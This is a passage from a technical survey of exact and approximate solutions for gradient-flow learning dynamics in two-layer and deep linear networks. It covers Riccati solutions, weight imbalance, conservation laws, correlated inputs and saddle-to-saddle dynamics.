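For example, a network can learn the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow. The canary and the salmon move, and the oak and the rose have roots. Only the canary flies, only the salmon swims, only the oak has bark and only the rose has petals. Each item has its own input component, which is 2 when the item is present and 0 otherwise, so the average of x x^T over the four items is the identity.

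M then has four patterns. The strongest, with singular value 1.32, holds what the items have in common. The next, at 0.87, separates animals from plants. The last two, both at 0.5, separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose. From a starting strength of 0.001, the half-times are 2.72 for the strongest pattern, 3.90 for the next and 6.21 for the last two. A network that has learned only the two strongest patterns gives flying a value of 0.5 for both the canary and the salmon, and 0 for the plants.

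The hierarchy of the data produces this order, because a distinction that many properties share has a larger singular value. The starting strength and the unit of time are free parameters, so the model predicts the order of learning but not the ages at which children reach each stage.

Saxe and colleagues tested the formula on a larger tree with 32 items and 1,000 properties. It approximated a linear network that started from small random weights reasonably well, even though those weights are not aligned with the patterns.

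### The matrix Riccati equation

Aligning the starting weights exactly requires knowing the patterns in M before training. In *Effect of Batch Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, Fukumizu (1998) solved the equations without assuming this alignment, in order to study overtraining, the rise of test error in networks with more hidden units than the task needs. The solution still requires a balanced start, U^T U = V^T V.

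The first step is to stack the two layers in one matrix with d + k rows and h columns, and to put the data into a symmetric matrix F:

Q = (V; U)
F = [0, M^T; M, 0]

Multiplying out the flow equations gives dV/dt = M^T U − V U^T U and dU/dt = M V − U V^T V. The terms with M together make up F Q. The cubic terms contain U^T U in one equation and V^T V in the other. At a balanced start these two matrices are equal, and they stay equal because their difference is conserved. Their sum is Q^T Q, so each is ½ Q^T Q, and both equations combine into

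dQ/dt = F Q − ½ Q Q^T Q

The matrix Z = Q Q^T contains everything needed to describe the network's function:

Z = [V V^T, V U^T; U V^T, U U^T]

Its lower left block is the network's matrix U V^T. The diagonal blocks determine the NTK, which for several outputs is the matrix (x · x') U U^T + (x^T V V^T x') I. By the product rule,

dZ/dt = F Z + Z F − Z²

This is a Riccati equation whose unknown is a matrix.

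### The closed solution

To solve it, write Z as

Z(t) = e^(Ft) Q_0 B(t)⁻¹ Q_0^T e^(Ft)

where Q_0 holds the starting weights, e^(Ft) is the matrix exponential and B is an unknown h-by-h matrix with B(0) = I. The two outer exponentials produce the terms F Z and Z F when Z is differentiated. What remains has to equal −Z², and this happens if

dB/dt = Q_0^T e^(2Ft) Q_0

The right-hand side does not contain B, so B follows by integration:

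B(t) = I + Q_0^T (∫ e^(2Fτ) dτ) Q_0, with τ running from 0 to t

The factor e^(Ft) Q_0 describes growth, and it would equal the weights exactly if the network's output remained negligible. For each pattern, F has the eigenvalue s_i for weights in which both layers agree with the pattern and −s_i for weights in which the layers have opposite signs. The exponential therefore multiplies the agreeing part by e^(s_i t) and the opposing part by e^(−s_i t).

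B starts at the identity and eventually grows as fast as the product of the two outer factors, so B⁻¹ makes the output level off at the target. For one input, one hidden unit and one output, the formula reduces to the logistic curve of the scalar model.

The solution determines the weights only up to a rotation of the hidden units, because a rotation leaves Q Q^T unchanged.

B is always invertible because it is the identity plus a matrix without negative eigenvalues. The formula therefore holds for any width and any numbers of inputs and outputs. Fukumizu's version expresses the integral through F⁻¹, which exists only if M is square and has full rank. Braun, Dominé and colleagues list both conditions among that version's assumptions in *Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge* (2022). They extended Fukumizu's solution to unequal numbers of inputs and outputs and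 rewrote it without the growing exponentials that make the original numerically unstable.

### Patterns that start on the same hidden units

The general solution shows that a strong pattern can delay a weaker one when both start on similar combinations of hidden units, an effect the aligned start leaves out. With targets of 3 and 1 again, starting strengths of 0.001, and a cosine of 0.9 between the two starting combinations, the strong pattern is hardly affected and reaches half its target at t = 1.34. The weak pattern reaches half its target at t = 4.28, instead of 3.45 with the aligned start.

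The strong pattern takes over the shared combination, and the weak one has to grow from the part of its weights outside that combination. That part has strength 0.001 × (1 − 0.9²) = 0.00019, and a weak pattern starting alone at 0.00019 would also take until t = 4.28.

Meanwhile, the network learns a false link from the input side of one pattern to the output side of the other. This link grows from 0.0009 to 0.098 at t = 1.45, and then training removes it. Braun and colleagues found such temporary peaks in networks with two inputs and two outputs, at roughly the time when a pattern is half learned. The false link stays small when training starts from very small weights, which is why the formula for aligned starts works so well for small random weights.

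### Large balanced starts and reversed tasks

If training reaches U V^T = M from a balanced start, the size of the starting weights has no influence on the final representation, since

(V V^T)² = V (V^T V) V^T = V (U^T U) V^T = M^T M

V V^T therefore ends as the square root of M^T M, and U U^T as the square root of M M^T. Braun and colleagues conclude that networks with large balanced initial weights can have fast exponential learning curves and still end with a representation shaped by the task. In their simulations, large unbalanced random weights gave equally fast curves, but the final representation did not match the task's structure.

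Some balanced initial weights never reach the target. Suppose a network has learned M and the task then changes to −M. Braun and colleagues show that the weights then lie exactly on a path to the saddle point at zero, as weights with w = −u do in the scalar model with a positive target. In the exact solution, the network unlearns the old task and never learns the new one. In simulations, rounding errors push the weights off this path, but only after a long delay. A one-layer network doesn't have this problem.

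### Imbalance proportional to the identity

Dominé and colleagues extended the solution to starting weights with

U^T U − V^T V = λ I

for any number λ. Now U^T U = ½ Q^T Q + ½ λ I and V^T V = ½ Q^T Q − ½ λ I. The extra terms are linear in Q, so F can absorb them:

F = [−½λ I, M^T; M, ½λ I]

The rest of the derivation does not change. The eigenvalues of F that belong to pattern i become ±sqrt(s_i² + λ²/4), half the rate R of the scalar model with imbalance λ. If the start is also aligned, each pattern follows the scalar solution for that imbalance. From starting strengths of 0.001, the half-times for the targets 3 and 1 are:

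| λ | Strong pattern | Weak pattern | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 3.45 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.158 | 0.171 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 0.068 | 0.069 | 1.0 |

As λ grows, the stages merge, and the network learns all its patterns at nearly the same speed, as a one-layer model does. With any nonzero λ, the network also avoids getting stuck on the reversed task, because it cannot reach the saddle point at zero.

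The two layers end up very different when λ is large. With λ = 10, the outgoing weights have a squared size of 10.8 for the strong pattern and 10.1 for the weak one, while the incoming weights have squared sizes of 0.83 and 0.10. The outgoing weights are almost the same size for both patterns and make up nearly all of the NTK, while the smaller incoming weights reflect the task. Dominé and colleagues call this a semi-structured lazy regime and found that it can help with transfer.

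Suppose the network that learned about the canary and the salmon has four hidden units. After training, it learns one new property of the canary through new outgoing weights that start at zero, with all other weights fixed. The property spreads more to items whose hidden values are more similar to the canary's. With λ = 0, the salmon's value for the new property is 37% of the canary's, and the oak's is 14%. These shares rise to 67% and 33% when λ is very large and positive, and fall to zero when λ is very large and negative, where the incoming weights are the large layer. This agrees with simulations by Dominé and colleagues, in which generalization to untrained items improved as λ increased.

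The condition on the imbalance restricts the width. If λ is positive, U^T U has full rank, so the network cannot have more hidden units than outputs. If λ is negative, the network cannot have more hidden units than inputs. The main theorem of Dominé and colleagues assumes that h equals the smaller of d and k.

They also argue that standard random weights approximately satisfy the condition in wide networks, because each entry of U^T U − V^T V approaches the corresponding entry of a multiple of the identity. That is true of single entries, but a wider network has more of them, and their small deviations add up. In a network with equal numbers of inputs, hidden units and outputs and a weight variance of 1/h, U^T U − V^T V is zero on average, but its eigenvalues have a typical size of about 1.4 at any large width, while those of U^T U average 1. The exact solution therefore does not describe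 training from these weights, however wide the network is.

### Why an arbitrary imbalance does not fit

Write Δ for the conserved matrix U^T U − V^T V and J for the diagonal matrix with −1 in the d rows that belong to V and +1 in the k rows that belong to U. The steps above now give

dQ/dt = F Q − ½ Q Q^T Q + ½ J Q Δ

with the original F. In the equation for Z = Q Q^T, the new term produces Q Δ Q^T. If Δ = λ I, this is λ Z and the equation still contains only Z. For any other Δ, Z does not determine Q Δ Q^T, so the equation has a second unknown. An equation for that unknown contains Q Δ² Q^T, and so on.

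The obstacle is easier to see in Q itself. In the solvable cases, F multiplies Q from the left, while the brake multiplies it from the right and only recombines the hidden units. These two operations commute, so one can let the weights grow first and then apply the brake. Δ also acts from the right, but it gives different hidden units different growth rates, so the result depends on whether growth or recombination comes first.

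Some special cases can be solved for any imbalance Δ. With a single hidden unit, Δ is a scalar. With an aligned initialization, each pattern follows its own scalar equation. When the inputs lie on a line and there is one output, only one number changes during training.

Even a network with two hidden units and one output is hard to solve exactly. *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (Jarvis, Lee et al., 2025) treats each unit as a separate pathway from input to output and has a closed formula for one pathway with any imbalance. But both pathways learn the same target, so as the faster one fits more of it, less remains for the slower one. The slower pathway's speed therefore keeps changing, and Jarvis and colleagues could not find a complete closed formula for it. They calculated numerically whether it ever starts to learn. The larger the imbalance of the faster pathway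 relative to the slower one, the more likely the network is to learn the whole task with a single unit.

### Weight regularization and phase transitions

Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, add a penalty on large weights to the loss. In the scaling used here, the penalty is (β/2)(|U|² + |V|²), where |U|² is the sum of the squared entries of U. The penalty adds −βQ to dQ/dt, so a balanced start leads to the same Riccati equation with F − βI in place of F. The same substitution gives the solution, and the growth rate of pattern i falls from s_i to s_i − β.

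A pattern survives only if s_i is greater than β, and its final strength is then s_i − β. In the example with singular values 3 and 1, the network learns nothing if β is above 3. At β = 2, it learns the strong pattern with strength 1 and ignores the weak one. Below β = 1, it learns both. As the penalty is lowered, the network therefore picks up patterns in the same order as it does over time when trained without a penalty.

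Ladewig and colleagues describe each of these thresholds as a second-order phase transition, which in physics means that a quantity grows continuously from zero once a control parameter passes a critical value. Training also slows down at the threshold, as physical systems do at such transitions. If β equals s_i exactly, the strength of an aligned, balanced pattern follows

m(t) = m_0 / (1 + 2 m_0 t)

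and decays towards zero like 1/t, while above the threshold it decays exponentially.

With three weight matrices instead of two, zero is a local minimum for every pattern at any positive β. For a pattern with s = 1, a second minimum appears when β falls below 0.47. Its loss becomes the lower of the two when β falls below 0.40, so the best strength jumps from 0 to 0.5, which is a first-order transition. Even then, gradient flow from sufficiently small weights converges to zero, because it cannot cross the barrier between the two minima.

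### More than two layers

Saxe and colleagues also solved deeper linear networks for aligned starts. If a network has L weight matrices and all of them start with the same strength in a pattern, the overall strength m of that pattern obeys

dm/dt = L m^(2 − 2/L) (s − m)

For L = 2, this is the logistic equation. For every larger L, integrating the equation gives the time at which m reaches a given value. Adding matrices makes the plateau at small starting weights much longer. With three weight matrices and a starting strength of 0.001, the half-times for the targets 3 and 1 are 3.14 and 9.14, compared with 1.33 and 3.45 for two. The plateau grows with the logarithm of 1/m_0 for two matrices and with the cube root of 1/m_0 for three. From a starting strength of 0.000001, the weaker pattern needs t = 99 to get halfway with three matrices.

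If the starting strength is not small, depth adds little to training time. Saxe and colleagues calculated that the number of steps stays finite as depth goes to infinity if the learning rate is chosen well for each depth. They confirmed this with linear networks of up to 100 layers trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Learning time was also independent of depth when the weight matrices started as random orthogonal matrices, which preserve lengths, but it grew with depth when the weights started as independent random values of the usual scale.

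If the initial weights are balanced but not aligned, the product W of all the weight matrices still follows an equation in W alone, but this equation contains fractional powers of W W^T and W^T W. With two layers, tracking V V^T and U U^T along with U V^T avoids the fractional powers and gives a quadratic equation. Ladewig and colleagues do the same for more layers, but the resulting equation has terms of third or higher degree, so the change of variables that solves the quadratic (Riccati) equation no longer applies. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* accordingly lists exact solutions from balanced starts only for networks with one hidden layer. For deeper networks, balance only simplifies the analysis of the singular values.

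## Where exact solutions stop: correlated inputs in more than one dimension

Xu and Ziyin's solution covers only inputs that lie on a line. They attribute this limit to a shortage of conservation laws in larger models, which "potentially implies the impossibility of solving a more general model than ours". Their argument assumes that the known laws are the only ones, and that a model can be solved only if its laws leave a single number free to change. The first assumption holds for laws that apply to every dataset, but particular datasets can have more. The second is false, because the Riccati solutions for white inputs work with far too few laws to meet that condition. Those solutions fail for correlated inputs, but for a different reason.

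### Counting the numbers that stay free

Take a two-layer linear network with d inputs, one output and more hidden units than inputs. From almost any starting point, the stacked matrix (U; V) has rank d + 1. The network has (d + 1)h weights, and the counting formula of Marcotte and colleagues gives (d + 1)(2h − d)/2 independent conservation laws. Subtracting leaves

d(d + 1)/2

numbers that training can still change. With 100 hidden units, the count is as follows:

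| Inputs d | Weights | Conservation laws | Numbers left free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 199 | 1 |
| 2 | 300 | 297 | 3 |
| 3 | 400 | 394 | 6 |
| 10 | 1,100 | 1,045 | 55 |
| 50 | 5,100 | 3,825 | 1,275 |

Xu and Ziyin suggest that there might be far fewer laws than weights. A wide network with few inputs has almost as many laws as weights, but adding hidden units never makes the two numbers equal. With 784 inputs, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, the laws leave 307,720 degrees of freedom at any width above 784.

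The width drops out because all hidden units move in the same way. Let Q = (V; U) be the stacked weights and E = M − U V^T C the remaining error, where C is the covariance matrix of the inputs and M the average of y x^T. Gradient flow is then

dQ/dt = H Q, with H = [0, E^T; E, 0]

Each column of Q holds the weights of one hidden unit, and H multiplies every column in the same way. The weights at time t are therefore Φ(t) Q_0, where Φ is a square matrix with d + 1 rows that starts at the identity. Let J be the diagonal matrix with −1 in the rows of V and +1 in the rows of U. Zhang and Peyré (2026) point out in *Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training* that Φ^T J Φ = J throughout training. This condition leaves Φ with d(d + 1)/2 free parameters.

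With one input, the condition leaves

Φ = [cosh T, sinh T; sinh T, cosh T]

where the single number T is the integral of the remaining error over time. Any two matrices of this form give the same product in either order, so only the total T matters. With more inputs the error can change direction during training, and the order of the changes matters. For three inputs and one output, the matrices Φ are the Lorentz transformations of special relativity, where two changes of velocity in different directions combine into a change of velocity and a rotation. The extra directions that Lie brackets add in the counting rule are rotations of this kind.

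### Laws that hold only for special data

The count includes only laws that hold on every dataset, and particular datasets can have more. With white inputs, for example, the network with one hidden unit had d − 2 further constants. *Conservation Laws from Data Symmetry in Neural Networks* describes a more systematic source of additional laws, symmetry in the data.

Suppose a task has three inputs, and shifting them in a circle does not change the target. A dataset can respect this symmetry by including the two shifted copies of every example. Starting from x = (1, 2, 0) with target 1, the copies are (0, 1, 2) and (2, 0, 1), and the averages are

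C = [5/3, 2/3, 2/3; 2/3, 5/3, 2/3; 2/3, 2/3, 5/3]
M = [1, 1, 1]

Consider the one-layer model f(x) = w · x. On arbitrary data it has no conservation laws, because its loss gradient can point in any direction. On these three examples, gradient flow gives dw/dt = M^T − C w, and subtracting the second component from the first gives

d(w_1 − w_2)/dt = −(w_1 − w_2)

The other differences between weights shrink at the same rate, so the ratio

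(w_1 − w_2) / (w_1 + w_2 − 2w_3)

stays constant. Another dataset with all its shifted copies would change the rate but not the law. Galley and colleagues tested this with four random examples, which the shifts expand to twelve. Over 150 steps of ordinary gradient descent, the ratio stayed constant almost to rounding error. On the four original examples alone, it drifted by several orders of magnitude more.

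The extra law depends on the loss. Squared error depends on the data only through averages such as C and M, and the data's symmetry simplifies these averages enough to give the loss a continuous symmetry. In the example, rotating w around the direction (1, 1, 1) leaves the loss unchanged, although the data have only a three-step symmetry. The general theorem covers linear and polynomial networks and a form of attention without softmax. If rotating a block of weights P from the left leaves the symmetric loss unchanged, the column space of P stays fixed during training.

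Many classification losses, such as the logistic loss, are non-polynomial analytic functions of the product of output and label. For these losses, Galley and colleagues prove that a finite symmetry of the data adds no conservation law for almost all starting weights. The gradient for an example and its symmetric copies is a weighted sum of their separate gradients. Because the Taylor series of the loss has infinitely many terms, the coefficients in this sum vary enough with the label that one can recover each separate gradient by combining the sums for different labels. Symmetric data can therefore move the parameters in as many directions as arbitrary data can.

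Even with squared error, this theorem barely constrains wide linear networks. With three shift-symmetric inputs, the relevant block P is the part of V perpendicular to (1, 1, 1). With one hidden unit, P is a single vector in a plane and its direction is fixed, which reduces the free numbers from three to two. With two or more hidden units, the columns of P almost always span the whole plane, so the theorem adds no constraint. Galley and colleagues do not claim to have found every law that symmetric data can produce.

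Counting conservation laws for a single fixed dataset cannot show that an exact solution is impossible. By a standard theorem on differential equations, a flow on D weights has D − 1 independent constants near any point where the weights are moving. For example, every point along a training run leads to the same final weights, so their values are constants of this kind. But writing the final weights as a formula in the current weights can be as difficult as solving the equations.

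### Solutions that need fewer laws

If the conservation laws leave one free variable m, gradient flow reduces to dm/dt = F(m), and the time needed to reach a given m is the integral of 1/F. This integral does not always give a usable formula, as the networks with power activations show.

A solution also does not require such a reduction. A network with 100 inputs, 100 hidden units and 100 outputs has 14,950 free dimensions, but with white inputs and a balanced start, the Riccati solution still gives the network's function at every time. This works because a change of variables makes the equations linear, and the matrix exponential solves linear equations with constant coefficients for any number of unknowns, without using conserved quantities.

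### How correlation breaks the Riccati equation

Correlated inputs cause trouble even in a network with one hidden unit. Let w be its incoming weights, a its outgoing weight and b the average of y x. With white inputs, the ratio ν = (w · b)/a obeys a Riccati equation. With covariance C the same calculation gives

dν/dt = |b|² − ν² + ν (w^T C w) − a (b · C w)

If C is the identity, the last two terms are ν(|w|² − a²) = −δν, where the imbalance δ = a² − |w|² is constant. For a general C, they depend on how w is aligned with the directions of high and low variance, so the equation has more than one unknown.

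The same thing happens in the matrix equations:

dU/dt = M V − U (V^T C V)
dV/dt = M^T U − C V (U^T U)

For white inputs, the two brackets are V^T V and U^T U, and a conservation law links them. For correlated inputs, the first bracket is V^T C V, and no conservation law links it to U^T U. Suppose C = [1, 0.6; 0.6, 1]. A hidden unit whose incoming weight vector has length 1 adds 1 to the diagonal of V^T V regardless of the vector's direction. It adds 1.6 to the diagonal of V^T C V if the vector points along (1, 1) and 0.4 if it points along (1, −1).

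The second equation has an additional problem, because C multiplies V from the left. The white-input derivation depends on the cubic terms only recombining hidden units, which commutes with the growth of the weights, but C scales some input directions more than others.

A change of variables moves C to a different place but does not remove it. If C is invertible, let G = C^(1/2) V and N = M C^(−1/2). The equations become

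dU/dt = (N − U G^T) G
dG/dt = C (N − U G^T)^T U

These are the equations for white inputs, except that C now acts as a set of learning rates for the first layer. In the example, the first layer learns four times as fast along (1, 1) as along (1, −1). Training now keeps U^T U − G^T C^(−1) G constant, but the Riccati derivation requires U^T U − G^T G to be constant.

One dimension is special because, when all inputs lie on a line, C only changes the learning rate of the whole first layer, which Xu and Ziyin's solution allows for. If the variances differ between directions, no single rescaling makes the inputs white.

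Whitening the data before training restores the solvable equations, but their solution gives the wrong timing for training on the original data. Suppose a network has to reproduce its two inputs, y = x, with the covariance above, and starts with balanced, aligned weights of strength 0.001 in each pattern. This case is solvable even without whitening because the patterns in M are also the eigenvectors of C. The network gets halfway to learning the sum of the inputs at t = 2.16 and their difference at t = 8.63. If it trains on whitened inputs from the same starting strength, the times are 2.82 and 5.10. Both networks end up computing y = x, but whitening delays the stronger pattern and speeds up the weaker one.

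### Equations for the function alone

If the equations for the weights are too hard, one could look for an equation in fewer unknowns. Zhang and Peyré show that the matrix Z = Q Q^T always has an equation of its own,

dZ/dt = H Z + Z H

since H depends on the weights only through U V^T, which is a block of Z. This holds for every width, starting point and covariance matrix, and for any differentiable loss on the network's matrix. The eigenvalues of J Z also stay constant. With two inputs and one output, Z has six different entries and J Z has three eigenvalues, which again leaves three free numbers.

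For white inputs, an unequal imbalance Δ = U^T U − V^T V does not introduce a second unknown, because Δ = Q^T J Q and so Q Δ Q^T = Z J Z. The general equation for Z is difficult because of its form. In a matrix Riccati equation, the quadratic part is Z R Z with a fixed matrix R, so a substitution can make the equation linear. In the general equation, the quadratic part takes two blocks out of Z, multiplies them by C and then multiplies the result by Z. Being quadratic does not make an equation exactly solvable, since the Lorenz equations, the textbook example of chaos, are also quadratic.

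A smaller candidate is U V^T, the matrix that gives the network's function. It follows a closed equation only if it determines the NTK. Marcotte and colleagues proved in 2023 that it does, for a given initialization, when Lie brackets of the gradients of its entries add no directions outside the span of those gradients. A linear network with one hidden unit satisfies this condition, but a wider one with several inputs does not.

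The problem appears in the network with two inputs and two hidden units that trained in four short stages. By the end of the fourth stage, its function had returned almost to zero and the conserved matrix had not changed. But the dot product of the weights from the two inputs had moved from 0 to about −0.01. This dot product is an off-diagonal entry of V V^T, so a training step on the first input now also changes the output for the second, an effect that can't be seen in the function or the conserved matrix.

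Tao (2026), in *When Parameter Gradient Flows Close in Representation Space*, worked out when the function does determine the NTK, for networks with more hidden units than inputs and more than outputs, and with full rank in each layer. The requirement is that one rule, fixed by the starting weights, gives the NTK from U V^T along every training run from that start, whatever smooth loss on U V^T drives the run. Tao proves that such a rule exists in only two cases:

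- the imbalance is λ I on the combinations of hidden units that the weights use, and (U; V) has the smallest rank that the two layers allow;
- (U; V) has rank d + k, and the nonzero eigenvalues of the imbalance take just one positive and one negative value.

With one input and one output, the imbalance has at most two nonzero eigenvalues, and if there are two, they have opposite signs. Weights drawn from a continuous distribution then satisfy the second condition with probability one. For any other numbers of inputs and outputs, with probability one they satisfy neither. The one-dimensional case is therefore special for the function as well as for the weights.

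The theorem concerns exact rules, but a very wide random network comes close to the second case. If the numbers of inputs and outputs stay fixed while the width grows, the nonzero eigenvalues of the imbalance, divided by the width, cluster around one positive and one negative value. Tao also requires the rule to work for all smooth losses, so a simpler description might still exist for squared error on a particular dataset.

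An equation for the function may exist but not be solvable. A network with one hidden unit has such an equation for every input covariance matrix, but Kunin and colleagues' solution requires white inputs.

### No known formula and no possible formula

To prove that no formula exists, one first has to say what counts as a formula. A common choice is the class of Liouvillian functions, which one can build from rational functions by repeatedly taking integrals, exponentials and roots of algebraic equations. This class leaves out some familiar functions. *Liouvillian first integrals of differential equations* (2026) works through the system

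dy/dt = 1, dz/dt = y − z²

The second line is a Riccati equation with a time-dependent coefficient. Substituting z = v'/v turns it into Airy's equation, v'' = t v, which standard software can solve. The system has a conserved quantity, a ratio expressed in Airy functions, but no Liouvillian one. It therefore counts as solved if Airy functions are allowed.

Park (2024), in *Absence of Closed-Form Descriptions for Gradient Flow in Two-Layer Narrow Networks*, proved that under mild conditions, gradient flow in these networks is not integrable, meaning it lacks the conserved quantities that would make its paths predictable. The proof uses differential Galois theory, which assigns to each linear differential equation a group of transformations whose structure shows whether the equation has Liouvillian solutions. To apply the theory to a nonlinear flow, mathematicians usually linearize the flow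 around a known solution.

Park's conditions cannot include every narrow linear network, because a network with one hidden unit and white inputs has a formula. As of late 2026, no published proof seems to rule out a formula for two-layer linear networks with correlated inputs. Tao, who developed the mathematics with AI tools, cites no such proof in an October 2026 review of related work. Tao's own theorem excludes an equation in U V^T alone, which does not rule out a formula. Researchers who study correlated inputs tend to use approximations. *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics and Generalization* (2026), for instance, starts the network from small random weights to keep the analysis tractable.

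A proof of impossibility would have to exclude the special covariance matrices for which solutions exist. The smallest test case has two inputs and one hidden unit. If the axes point along the eigenvectors of C, with variances c_1 and c_2, the equations are

da/dt = b_1 w_1 + b_2 w_2 − a (c_1 w_1² + c_2 w_2²)
dw_1/dt = a b_1 − c_1 a² w_1
dw_2/dt = a b_2 − c_2 a² w_2

and a² − w_1² − w_2² is constant, which leaves two free numbers. If c_1 = c_2, the solution for white inputs applies after rescaling. For unequal variances, no formula for arbitrary starting weights seems to be known, and the count of conservation laws does not rule one out. The right-hand sides are polynomials, so the algebraic methods behind proofs like Park's could in principle decide the question.

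Such a proof would not mean that training is erratic. *Tame topology and non-integrability of dynamical systems* (Hajto and Mohseni, 2020) gives an example of a gradient system that is neither integrable nor chaotic. Its trajectories are tame in a precise geometric sense, which prevents them from oscillating or spiralling forever.

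## What can still be calculated for correlated inputs

No general formula for the weights is known when inputs are correlated, but theorists can still calculate where training ends, how it behaves in the limit of very small starting weights, and how averages behave in very large networks.

### The endpoint without the path

If C is invertible, only one linear function minimizes the squared error, and almost every run of a two-layer network with one output converges to it. The starting weights affect the final function when some combination of inputs never varies in the training data, for example because there are fewer examples than inputs. Many functions then fit the data perfectly.

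In the one-layer model f(x) = β · x, gradient flow is dβ/dt = b − Cβ, where b is the average of y x. The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so β moves only along combinations of them and converges to the perfect fit nearest to its starting point.

A two-layer network follows dβ/dt = M g instead, where M is the preconditioning matrix. If M depends only on β, one can try to read this equation as a descent in a space with a different measure of distance. Suppose a convex function Φ has the inverse of M as its matrix of second derivatives. By the chain rule,

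d∇Φ(β)/dt = M⁻¹ dβ/dt = g

This is a mirror flow. The gradient ∇Φ(β), instead of β itself, moves along combinations of the training inputs. Two perfect fits differ by a vector perpendicular to all training inputs, so at the end of training the function

Φ(β) − ∇Φ(β_0) · β

has zero slope in every direction that keeps the fit perfect. Since it is convex, the endpoint minimizes it among all perfect fits. The argument works for any input covariance, but it loses all information about time.

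Woodworth and colleagues found the penalty for diagonal networks, in which every coefficient has weights of its own, β_i = w_i² − v_i², and all weights start at α. The flow multiplies w_i and divides v_i by the same factor, so β_i = 2α² sinh(θ_i), where θ_i is proportional to the time integral of g_i. Inverting this relation gives the slope of the penalty, and the penalty itself is

Q(β) = α² × sum over i of q(β_i/α²), with q(z) = z arcsinh(z/2) − sqrt(4 + z²) + 2

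The formula reproduces the two known limits. It gives the sum of squares for large α, because q(z) is close to z²/4 for small z, and the sum of absolute values as α goes to zero, because q(z) grows like |z| ln|z| for large z.

The solution can approach the second limit extremely slowly as α shrinks. For a single training example x = (1, 0.9) with target 1, a large α leads to β = (0.55, 0.50), while the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values is (1, 0). Training ends at (0.73, 0.30) with α = 0.01, and reaching (0.99, 0.01) requires α = 10⁻¹⁰. Woodworth and colleagues proved that an exponentially small α is enough to get close to the sparse solution, whereas a polynomially large α is enough for the large-α solution. They suggest that this asymmetry explains why earlier experiments had trouble showing the sparse limit.

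Azulay and colleagues added unequal layers to the diagonal model. Which of the two penalties applies then depends on α/(1 − s²), where α is the starting scale and s the starting shape, so a strong imbalance has the same effect as a large scale.

With one hidden unit, f(x) = a w^T x, the inverse of M is not the matrix of second derivatives of any function. Azulay and colleagues got around this by multiplying it by a positive function of β, which changes the speed along the path but not the path. Kunin and colleagues showed that the factor sqrt(κ + δ) works for every imbalance δ, where κ = sqrt(δ² + 4|β|²) as before. If β never passes through zero and training reaches a perfect fit, the endpoint minimizes

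⅓ (κ − 2δ) sqrt(κ + δ) − sqrt(κ_0 − δ) (β_0/|β_0|) · β

among all perfect fits, where κ_0 is the starting value of κ. The first term favours small coefficients, and the second favours the direction in which β started.

The weights give the same endpoint more directly. Since dw/dt = a g, the part of w perpendicular to all training inputs, w_⊥, never changes. If β_min is the smallest perfect fit, then the endpoint is

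β = β_min + a w_⊥

and the conserved number δ = a² − |w|² fixes the size of a:

a² = c + sqrt(c² + |β_min|²), with c = ½ (δ + |w_⊥|²)

Kunin and colleagues state this formula for data with one unseen direction, but the derivation holds for any number of unseen directions. They also noticed that changing the sign of the second term seems to cover runs in which *a* changes sign, and the derivation explains why.

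Suppose the target is y = x_1, the first two inputs have the covariance [1, 0.6; 0.6, 1], and a third input is zero in every training example. Starting from β = (0.06, 0, 0.08), training ends at (1, 0, 0.08) for an imbalance of δ = 10, (1, 0, 0.26) for δ = 0 and (1, 0, 1.29) for δ = −10. At δ = 10, the third coefficient stays at its starting value, as in linear regression. At δ = −10, the network nearly keeps the starting ratio between the third coefficient and the first, so it responds more strongly to the third input, which was always zero in training, than to x_1.

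### Jumps between saddle points

Very small starting weights also simplify the problem, because the input covariance C has almost no influence while the weights stay small, apart from its effect on the average of y x^T. The equations multiply that average by one weight, whereas C appears only in products of three weights.

In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) studied how gradient flow leaves the saddle point at the origin. As the starting size α goes to zero, the plateau lasts so long that the fastest-growing pattern becomes arbitrarily large relative to all others. They proved that the network then follows the path of a network with one hidden unit per layer, up to a rotation of the hidden units. This path leads to the best function that such a narrow network can compute, which is usually another saddle in a wider network.

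The theorem requires neither white inputs nor a balanced start, and it covers convex losses other than squared error, but the fastest pattern must be unique. The theorem holds with probability one for networks with two or three weight matrices. For deeper networks, Jacot and colleagues proved only that it holds with probability at least one half, because they could not rule out that training gets stuck at the origin. The escape time grows like ln(1/α) with two weight matrices and like α^(−(L−2)) with L > 2 matrices.

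They conjecture that the same thing happens at every later saddle, with the rank of the network's matrix rising each time. The proof is incomplete because the run might approach the next saddle from an unfavourable direction, and because in deeper networks the later saddles have a different local shape from the origin.

If the conjecture holds, the dynamics of a two-layer network with correlated inputs become easy to calculate in the limit of small α. For the covariance [1, 0.6; 0.6, 1] used earlier and targets y_1 = 2x_1 and y_2 = x_2, the average of y x^T is [2, 1.2; 0.6, 1]. Its singular values are 2.56 and 0.50, so the first drop in loss comes at about t = 0.39 ln(1/α). On the plateau before the drop, the incoming weights settle in a direction 36 degrees from the x_1 axis. The input direction of the best rank-one fit is 10 degrees from that axis, so the weights turn by 26 degrees while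 the loss falls. Known formulas do not describe this turn, but its duration does not depend on α, so it becomes negligible relative to the plateau as α shrinks.

The loss drops from 2.5 to 0.29 and stays there. The remaining weights grow at rate 0.55, starting from the size they reached on the first plateau, and the second drop follows at about t = 1.84 ln(1/α). With white inputs and the same targets, the drops would come at 0.50 and 1.00 times ln(1/α), so the correlation speeds up the first pattern and delays the second.

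Jacot and colleagues tested the conjecture on matrix completion, where a network must fill in the missing entries of a matrix. A network with four weight matrices and width 100, trained on a 10-by-10 matrix of rank 3, showed three plateaus. They also trained the network on 20% of the entries of a 30-by-30 matrix of rank 1. When the weights started small, the test error approached zero. In the kernel regime, the learned matrix had nearly full rank and did no better than predicting zero everywhere.

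#### Dormant and active units

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues turned this picture into an algorithm in *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), for two-layer networks with any activation function that is zero at zero. The algorithm divides the hidden units into dormant ones, whose weights are still tiny, and active ones.

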